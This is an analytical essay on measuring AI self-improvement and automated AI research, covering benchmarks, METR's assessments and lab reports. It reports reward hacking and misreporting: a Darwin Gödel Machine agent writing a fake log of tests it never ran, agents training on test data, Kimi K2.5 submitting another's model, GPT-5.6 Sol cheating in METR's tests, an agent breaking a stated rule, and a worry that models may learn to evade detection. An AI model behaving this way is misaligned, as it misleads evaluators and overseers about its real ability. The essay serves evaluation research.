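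The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. At each step, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent analyses the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 steps, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

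The language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. The changes included better tools for editing files and a routine that generates several solutions and picks the best. They weren't specific to one model, since Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that a harness developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the first agent was deliberately basic, which left a lot of room for such improvements.

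This study includes the comparison that RSI-Env lacks. In a control experiment, only the original agent, not its descendants, wrote modifications. The control improved less than the full system, which is good evidence that the better agents were also better at modifying agents.

A higher programming score is a weaker sign of an agent's ability to improve itself than the designers assumed. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later system, is based on this mismatch between score and ability. It judges an agent by its descendants' scores instead of its own, and it outperformed earlier self-improving agents.

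#### Do the gains carry over?

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of self-improving agent on six games. One agent keeps notes on strategy, another revises its prompts and tools, and the third, HyperAgents, can edit all of its own code. Each agent practised on one game, revising itself after each task while its language model stayed the same. The researchers then compared the final version with the original.

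| Test | Cases in which the agent improved |
|---|---|
| Tasks it had already met | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |

The gains were common on tasks similar to the practice tasks, but appeared in at most half of the tests on a different game. HyperAgents also improved in five of eight tests on games that need a different main skill. Some of these results are fragile because two of the games have only five test tasks each.

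HyperAgents was free to rewrite the part of the agent that makes improvements, but none of the changes that survived in the main runs affected that part. Xu and colleagues therefore ran an extra experiment on one game, in which they explicitly allowed such changes. The original harness scored 0.751. It reached 1.207 when the improving part stayed fixed and 1.326 when that part could change too, so about 80% of the gain came without changing the improving part. The remaining 0.119 is small compared with the effect of switching language models, which produced scores from 0.941 to 1.326.

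### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

An AI system building a more capable successor may be unable to tell whether the successor's answers are right, which makes the successor hard to supervise. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's judgements. As in RSI Arena, they measure the share of a gap that a method closes. Here the gap is between the weak model's score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers.

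In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a student model using a weaker teacher. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

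This is one of the strongest results for automated research on a well-defined problem, and the student ended up far better than its teacher. But the agents that designed the training were much more capable than either model. The student also already had most of the ability from its original training, and the method was meant to bring it out. A perfect score would mean only that the student did as well as it would have with ordinary training on correct answers.

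The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that had the correct answers, but a system training a successor beyond its own understanding would have no such service.

The methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, and the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

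### Judging its own progress

In nearly all these experiments, people supplied the measure of progress. A system that improves itself over many rounds needs its own measure to choose which changes to keep, because the old tests stop being informative as it gets better.

Even a fairly accurate measure may not be enough. Suppose a system considers 200 changes and correctly judges whether a change is good or bad 75% of the time. If 100 of the changes are improvements, it keeps 75 good changes and 25 bad ones. If only 20 are improvements, it keeps 15 good changes and 45 bad ones, and it will probably get worse.

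*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents build tests of this kind. Nine agents each designed an exam of at least 100 questions in programming, office work and reasoning, with a limit of three hours, $100 for their own reasoning and $100 for trial runs. The researchers gave each exam to 13 language models and checked whether the resulting ranking matched that of 14 established benchmarks.

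The best exams put about 75% of pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%, and the benchmarks' own rankings differ enough to limit any exam to about 91%. For comparison, the researchers made an exam of 120 questions drawn at random from public sources that people had selected. It ordered 68% of pairs correctly, and only four of the eight agents with complete results did better on the same models.

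Agents could also fit their exams too closely to the scores they saw, which covered four models on six of the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1's exam best reproduced the scores on those six but was not the best on the eight hidden benchmarks. Grok 4.7 gave almost all the weight in office work to six of its 20 questions so that the results would match the scores it could see.

Each agent had only one try, so the ranking of agents is uncertain. The task was also easier in one respect than judging one's own progress, because the 13 models came from different developers and generations, while two successive versions of one system may differ by a point or two.

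Self-improving systems can also produce false evidence about their own work. Sakana AI describes an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The agent later read the log and treated its code as tested.

### What a clean test would need

To show that a system can build something more capable than itself, an experiment should start with a copy of the builder and give the copy no stronger model to learn from, because any gain may otherwise come from the stronger model's teaching.

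The evaluation should be hidden, and broad enough that a loss in science counts against a gain in factual recall. It should include long tasks and the task of improving an AI system, which could be tested by giving the old and new versions the same unfamiliar model to improve and comparing the results. The evaluation also needs far more than 30 questions. To distinguish a three-point difference from chance when scores are near 50%, two systems would each have to answer roughly 2,200 independent questions, although fewer are needed if both answer the same ones.

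The experiment should run for several generations, because the first may only fix obvious faults in the starting system, and later gains may shrink.

Finally, it needs comparison runs with the same computing budget. In one, the original system does the building in every round, which shows whether its successors are better builders. In another, a standard training recipe or an ordinary search program replaces the agent, which shows how much of the gain depended on the agent. Researchers should repeat each run several times, since most results so far come from single runs.

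| Experiment | Starts at the builder's level | Broad hidden evaluation | Builders replaced by their products | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSI-Env | Yes | Four benchmarks | Yes | Stronger outside builders only |
| Kimi run in RSIBench-Data | Yes, but with a stronger model available | No | No | Untrained model only |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, harness only | No | Yes | Original agent as builder |
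| SelfImprove-Bench | Yes, harness only | Games only | In one extra experiment | Fixed improver, one game |
| Weak-to-strong research | No | Three related tasks | No | Human researchers |

Laboratories' own reports of AI-led research don't show whether an AI system has built something more capable than itself, because people and AI systems build the models together and nobody repeats the work without the AI for comparison. University groups could run a controlled test on a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, but if it failed, that would reveal little about frontier models, which are much better at engineering. Only the developer can retrain the weights of most frontier models, so outside researchers can't run the full test without the developer's cooperation.

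## When is a high score misleading?

A test score can overstate an agent's ability. The agent may have broken the rules of the test, already known the answer, or fitted its work so closely to the visible measure that the gain disappears on anything else. Messick calls all of these construct-irrelevant variance, but evaluators have to look for each problem in a different place.

### Cheating in PostTrainBench

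Reward hacking means raising the score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Rank and colleagues audited a batch of newer agents in PostTrainBench and found 23 cases of training on test data across five agents. In another case, Kimi K2.5 submitted somebody else's finished model. The benchmark's rules forbid both.

Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the 23 cases, in 84 runs. Eight of its cases came from its 12 attempts at the programming benchmark, so it apparently broke the rules in most of those attempts.

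The benchmark's AI judge looked for violations by reading the code each run left behind. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score. This removes the reward for cheating, but it doesn't measure the agent's real ability, because an agent that copied test questions might have trained a decent model without them. Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% in programming, while the usually weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 42.4%, and the penalty probably explains much of that gap.

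The judge can also miss cheating. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs cheat, that honest runs score 30% and cheating ones 80%, and that the judge catches eight of the ten. The two missed runs raise the average of the runs that pass only from 30% to about 31%, but they are the two highest scores. Anyone who picks out an agent's best results should therefore check them by hand. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89% in function calling, which beat Google's own release. That run presumably passed the judge, but the same agent cheated on that benchmark with three of the four base models.

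Some of these violations look like accidents. The function-calling dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. In another run, the same agent acknowledged after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use a paid OpenAI service to generate training data, then used it at about the seventh hour. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could see.

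There is only thin evidence that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, although Rank and colleagues conclude this and Clark repeats it in *ImportAI 449*. Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 also cheated, but Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as either of them, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.

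Zhou and colleagues found that a common evaluation set-up was open to manipulation, and they built a stricter one for their own benchmark.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) faced a harder version of this problem in June, when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy.

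| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same evaluation, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

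The estimate moves so much because of how METR calculates it. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. Suppose that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, and that an agent completes half of its ten-hour tasks, so its horizon is ten hours. If evaluators then reclassify cheating runs as successes, and these make up about a third of the attempts, the success rate on those tasks rises to 84% and the odds rise from 1 to about 5. Four doublings of task length bring the odds back down to about 1, so the horizon becomes about 160 hours, which makes the agent look 16 times as capable.

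METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, but the result then depends heavily on how much of the cheating METR detects. This method also assumes the model can't do any task on which it cheated, which may be wrong. Leaving those runs out leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Leaving them out may also overstate the model's ability, if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do honestly. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

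METR believes that how much a model cheats can depend on the instructions in the harness and the exact wording of a task, so two evaluators using the same tasks might measure different time horizons for the same model.

METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. This judgement is reasonable but weaker than a measurement. The other scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

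### Answers the agent already had

An agent can also score too high without breaking any rule, because it has seen some of the solutions before. If it remembers the answers to 20 of 100 tasks and can solve half of the others, it scores 60%, although it would solve only 50% of new tasks. Outsiders often can't correct for this. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* that developers disclose only part of the training data of many models, so it is uncertain whether a model has seen a given test.

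Agents with internet access can look up solutions. The Terminal-Bench team reports that this is the most common loophole agents use on its public benchmark of tasks in a terminal. The team now uses an AI judge to check every successful attempt that developers submit to its leaderboard.

A test of successor-building can be contaminated through either the agent or the model it trains. The agent's training data may have included a good recipe for the task, and the model's may have included test questions. Opus 4.6, for example, trained a model on a public dataset that contained problems derived from the programming test, a mistake that a careful human engineer could easily make.

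Evaluators have several defences, and each makes the test less like real work or limits what it can cover.

The safest method is to use unpublished questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their shadow evaluations, because there is no published answer for the agent to remember or find. But researchers have to hold back finished work for this, and each question loses its value once the paper appears, so samples stay small. The questions are also limited to what an academic team could afford to answer, and a frontier laboratory's problems may be quite different. Zhou and colleagues take the easier step of keeping the test data private, which hides the answers but can't stop an agent from using a recipe it remembers.

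Another defence is to stop agents from gaining an advantage by remembering known solutions. MLS-Bench (Lyu and colleagues) shows agents the strongest human method its designers could reproduce, so an agent that merely remembers this method can only match it. The drawback is that the agent gets working code for the best methods, whereas a researcher would have to find them and work out which ones apply. A laboratory would also value an agent that replaced an outdated component with a better published one, but MLS-Bench gives little credit for that. The defence also fails if the designers left out a better published method.

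Lyu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also cut off internet access. This doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and it takes away the papers and documentation that engineers use every day. When Lyu and colleagues gave their agents a web search tool on nine tasks, the gains were generally modest and no larger than those from an ordinary round of revision. The loss is probably greater in tasks that start from minimal code, because agents in MLS-Bench are already given the best human methods.

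Rank and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted internet access for realism, since the agents have to find their own training data. This access also makes the test questions easy to download.

### Fitting the score the agent can see

Even an honest agent with no prior exposure can earn a misleadingly high score if it fits its work too closely to the tests it can see. Lyu and colleagues found this when they gave AI systems extra computation on a few quick MLS-Bench tasks.

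The researchers tried four ways of using the test results. In the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 16 independent attempts, and in the second, it refined a single attempt with up to 16 tests. Both often raised the best score, but the gains soon levelled off. The third was the evolutionary search, which had lowered Gemini's scores in the hidden setting and now ran for up to 80 rounds. In the fourth, the researchers used the test results to update the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so that it would write better programs.

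The weight updates had the same effect as the evolutionary search. Scores in the two visible settings held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden one fell. If the researchers had reported only the visible scores, the extra search would have looked harmless or useful.

Luck can explain part of such a pattern. If all the candidate programs are equally good and chance moves each visible score by about 2 points in either direction, the best of three programs will look about 1.7 points better than it really is, and the best of 80 nearly 5 points better. But picking a lucky program would leave the hidden score unchanged on average. A fall in the hidden score therefore suggests that the search found changes that improved performance in the visible settings and hurt it elsewhere.

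The experiments were small, and the one with weight updates covered only two tasks. Lyu and colleagues also found some evidence in the other direction in their main benchmark, where agents had at most three tests. The researchers marked one setting of each task as unlike the others. For most models, especially the strong ones, the gap between that setting and the others shrank from the agent's first proposal to its final one, so ordinary revision seems to produce improvements that carry over to different settings. This evidence is weaker than a hidden setting would give, because the agents could apparently see their results in all three settings. Still, three tests offer far fewer chances to fit the measure than 80 rounds of search do.

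PostTrainBench can have the same problem. Its agents may run the target benchmark's evaluation while they work, and the final score comes from that same benchmark. An agent can therefore follow the rules and still pick the version of its model that scored best on the test used to grade it.

Developers can do this on a larger scale by preparing their agents for a well-known test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) argues that influential benchmarks give competing developers an incentive to direct their post-training strategically. Hidden settings help against both kinds of fitting, but only while they stay hidden, and every score an evaluator reports back reveals a little about them.

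### Is finding a loophole a sign of ability?

One could object that evaluators who discard cheating runs throw away good evidence. An optimizer brings about outcomes that rank high on an objective, and an agent that finds an unforeseen route to a high score does this. The agent would earn many bits on Yudkowsky's measure for reaching an outcome that few runs reach, even if the evaluators disapproved of its route.

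Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating took software skill, because the model had to work out how the test environment operated. METR also saw it reason a good deal about the evaluation it was in. An evaluator who recorded those runs only as "failed" would leave out important information about the model.

PostTrainBench is meant to measure whether an agent can improve a model, and a score obtained by cheating is poor evidence that it can. In one run, Kimi K2.5 submitted somebody else's model because, by its own account, all its attempts at training had produced garbage, which suggests that it couldn't do the task. An agent can also raise its score with little skill by copying test questions into the training data, or with no skill by mistaking a test set for a training set.

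Forecasters should count runs that score well through memorisation or cheating as failures. A model that has memorised an exam may be no better at new problems, in which case a laboratory would gain nothing by building on it. An agent that often cheats also slows the laboratory down, because somebody has to check its successes.

Submitting a borrowed model earned Kimi K2.5 no credit, but the operator of a mild optimizer has more reason to worry about this behaviour. A restrained system could obtain a stronger one the same way, without knowing how to train anything. An agent that breaks an explicit rule after hours of failure might also break a rule against building or running an unrestrained system.

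Evaluators should report the rate and kind of cheating separately from the score. Where possible, they should also close the loophole and run the task again, since an agent that then succeeds without cheating had the ability all along. However, METR warns that if future models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to avoid detection.

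## Do test scores predict faster AI development?

The most useful independent check on tests of successor-building is the speed of AI development itself. If the tests measure the right ability, rising scores should go with faster progress at the laboratories that use the agents. Agents' scores have risen several-fold since 2024, and there is now evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up too, though researchers disagree about how much and why.

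High-scoring agents speed up progress only if they do a substantial amount of a laboratory's real research and their work makes the next improvement arrive sooner. Benchmarks provide little evidence of either. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Anthropic concedes much the same in *When AI builds itself*, arguing that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can reveal how much AI speeds up AI development.

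### What one could measure inside a laboratory

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of this kind. Some track how much of the research AI systems do, some the speed of progress, and others whether people can still oversee the work.

| Indicator | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI-research tests | Real research has vaguer goals and takes longer |
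| People, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks | The result depends on how skilled the people are |
| How often oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research | It doesn't show whether the system would do so unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models may recognise that they are in a test |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | The saving can have several causes |
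| Speed-ups that staff report | People judge their own productivity badly |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | The decisions may be poor |
| How researchers spend their time | A change in company priorities also shifts it |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Reviewers miss some of them |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | The systems may hide them |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Hiring also depends on funding and the job market |
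| How the company divides its compute | Customer demand also affects it |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Larger training runs raise it too |
| What AI systems may do without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The fifth indicator, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, comes closest to measuring progress directly. But it doesn't show whether the best achievable score has changed, and better data or human ideas could reduce the compute needed as easily as agents could.

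Headcount is hard to interpret because a company that automates research won't necessarily employ fewer researchers. Alan Chan and colleagues point out that people's work can become more valuable until automation is complete, because each person directs more of it. Anthropic's experience so far fits this. Its technical teams kept growing while the share of juniors among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% in about 18 months, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the company's internal study.

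Most of these indicators also lag. A company can count defects, hours or saved compute only after agents have done the work, and by then there may be little time to respond.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

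In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

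Using Claude as the rater is a weakness, since AI graders can favour models of their own family, as one did in *FrontierPhysics*. Written records may also omit some of the human contribution, such as when a researcher thinks through a problem on a walk and doesn't write about it in Slack. The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it.

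Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only whether people or agents do the work, and a laboratory can give a task to an agent without finishing it any sooner.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of model output a day at public prices.

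These figures measure activity, including the time agents spend on bad ideas, and OpenAI warns that progress probably won't rise as fast. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's data on task success are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or a complete change of plan, so this figure alone doesn't show how much human time the agents saved.

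OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. The benchmarks also cover little high-level planning, so neither they nor OpenAI's usage data can yet show how good agents would be at choosing a research direction.

### Has progress sped up?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

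METR estimates that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

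METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. On these figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, a large effect but less than a doubling, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

#### Earlier estimates

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction over the autumn. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,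 gives that card's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times. The estimate in a later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

These numbers are compatible. A total acceleration of 1.9 times, of which AI contributes 1.7, would still not amount to a doubling due to AI.

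Epoch AI's own index, which covers public models from many developers, has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. This is weaker evidence against an acceleration than it seems, because a new model takes months to train and release, and an effect of AI on research would show up inside a laboratory first. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with an unchanged rate apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check the unreleased models' scores, though, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

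#### A criterion made of test scores

METR's measure has a more basic problem as a criterion, because it consists of benchmark results. Campbell and Fiske warned that two measures can agree because they share a method. If a laboratory trains its models on tasks that resemble benchmarks, the models' scores on machine-learning tests and on a general capability index could both rise faster without an equal gain in anything else. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Its estimate therefore applies to well-specified tasks and is narrower than AP's (2026) report that Anthropic is "developing" its systems around twice as quickly.

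Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the longest task a model can complete grows from one hour to two, then four, then eight, over equal periods of time. Progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. A capability index involves a similar choice of units, so progress that is twice as fast on one index may not be twice as fast on another.

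#### Did the scores predict it?

The best medal rate on MLE-bench nearly doubled between October 2024 and May 2025, within the period METR uses as its baseline for the old rate of progress. The medal rate then more than doubled again, and this time Anthropic's progress sped up too.

These two intervals suggest that a given rise in the score has no fixed effect on progress, though two are too few to establish a pattern, especially as the harnesses changed too. One plausible reason is that people rarely delegate to an agent that fails most of the time, because checking and repairing its work takes longer than doing the work themselves. Once the agent succeeds often enough, they may suddenly delegate a great deal.

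Scores and progress rising together is also weak evidence that one caused the other, since almost everything at these companies has grown since 2024. According to the Russian report on Anthropic's internal study, the company adopted agents while it was growing quickly and reorganising its departments, so nobody can isolate the agents' effect. A laboratory could get better evidence by giving its newest agents to randomly chosen teams a month before the other teams and comparing how much the two groups achieve. The experiment would still miss effects on the company as a whole, such as competition between teams for the same chips.

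### The case that acceleration has begun

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that his essay also urged an industry-wide slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its claims about faster research at the same time as its chief scientist called for a slowdown. AI companies have an interest in appearing to progress quickly, but a company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to ask for tighter limits on its own business.

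Mowshowitz goes further and argues that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do all the work of AI development, less than a year away. He also points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both underestimated the acceleration, which is a reason to take the faster forecasts seriously.

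METR's other findings give some support to this view. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

However, this acceleration is not yet the loop that Good described. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the speed-up comes from people using AI as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. A laboratory could work at 1.7 times its old speed indefinitely without an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining.

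### Why a faster agent may not mean a faster laboratory

Claude Mythos Preview made the program in Anthropic's training-code task run about 52 times faster. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but the best estimate is that it made the company as a whole about twice as productive.

The formula that gives the effect of a faster training program on a whole project can explain much of this gap. It is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If agents speed up 60% of the work tenfold and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs

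$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/10} = \frac{1}{0.46} \approx 2.2$$

times faster. The other 40% of the work now takes up 87% of the remaining time. Even infinitely fast agents could only raise the total speed-up from 2.2 to 2.5.

The same formula shows why an automation index is a poor guide to speed.

| Share of the work that runs ten times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.2 |
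| 90% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10 |

Going from 26% to 60% adds less than one to the speed-up factor, while the last ten percentage points almost double it. Alan Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate nearly all of its research and see little acceleration because one human activity, such as choosing the overall direction, limits the overall pace. Automating that activity would barely change the index but could greatly speed up progress.

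Anthropic's figures are easily consistent with a speed-up of 1.7. If the 26% of work that Claude leads goes ten times faster, the 64% on which it collaborates goes 1.4 times faster, and the remaining 10% doesn't change, the work as a whole goes about 1.7 times faster. The two speeds are guesses, and the calculation treats the index's shares as shares of working time, which they may not be. But it shows that modest help with most of the work can matter more than very large help with a quarter of it. In this example, speeding up only the work that Claude leads would give a speed-up of just 1.3.

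The 12-fold gains that employees report may be exaggerated. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. But even if the polls were accurate, they would be consistent with METR's estimate, because a 12-fold gain on 45% of the work and none on the rest also gives an overall gain of 1.7-fold.

#### People have to check the work

Amdahl's law assumes the rest of the work takes as long as before, but faster agents can make it take longer. If checking their output adds time equal to 10% of the original project, the speed-up in the first example falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

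The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but that the real productivity gain is unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the constraint. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions would take more than half the working week.

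Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports another finding from Anthropic's study, that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that worked twice as fast would shorten a typical session by only about 10%. People don't necessarily lose the time agents spend waiting, because one person can run several agents and let most of them wait. But the finding suggests that speed gains on a timed benchmark, where nobody has to approve anything, will be smaller in office work.

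A laboratory can relax this constraint by checking less, which may speed up progress even if the agents haven't improved. It can also let agents check one another, but this works only as well as the agents can judge evidence.

#### Experiments need chips

Agents can write experiments faster than a laboratory can run them. Suppose a team has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, and agents raise the number it can write from 100 to 1,000. The team still runs 100, so it gains only by choosing better ones, and that takes the research judgement that agents lacked in the tests on unpublished papers.

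OpenAI describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other limits disappear. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but compute had also grown so much since 2025 that the agents can't be credited with the whole increase. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that month, the compute allocated to that class of model fell by 59% within a week. About 85% of the freed compute went to other models, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for it, which suggests that chips are scarce.

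Researchers disagree about how much compute limits progress. Alan Chan and colleagues cite work that treats compute and research labour as complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. If that is right, ten times as much research labour on the same chips might barely speed up progress. But agents could also ease the limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Progress at Anthropic has accelerated without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that agents may already be doing this.

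#### Small gains may not survive at large scale

Nearly every benchmark that tests model-building uses small models, but a training method's value can change with scale. Alan Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a budget of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at a budget 30 times larger. An agent that invented something like the transformer and tested it only on a small model would have underestimated how much it helps larger models.

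The opposite can happen too. Suppose that a new method saves a third of the compute in a small test, which makes it 1.5 times as efficient as the old one, and that this ratio falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10,000 times the original scale, the ratio is

$$1.5 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.98$$

so the method has become slightly worse than the one it replaced. The gap between a 48-GPU-hour benchmark run and a frontier training run is larger than that.

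The autoresearch agent's improvements carried over to a larger model, but one of the weak-to-strong training methods made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4. A laboratory can find out whether an improvement carries over by testing it at several model sizes, but each larger test takes chips from other work.

### What the safety frameworks measure

AI companies need a more certain answer than forecasters do, because they have promised to take precautions when AI's contribution to research crosses a threshold. Alan Chan and colleagues summarise how three companies defined this threshold in early 2026.

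| Company | Threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | The pace of progress |
| OpenAI, "High" level | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | How much the model helps researchers |
| Google DeepMind | The model could significantly accelerate AI development | What the model is able to do |

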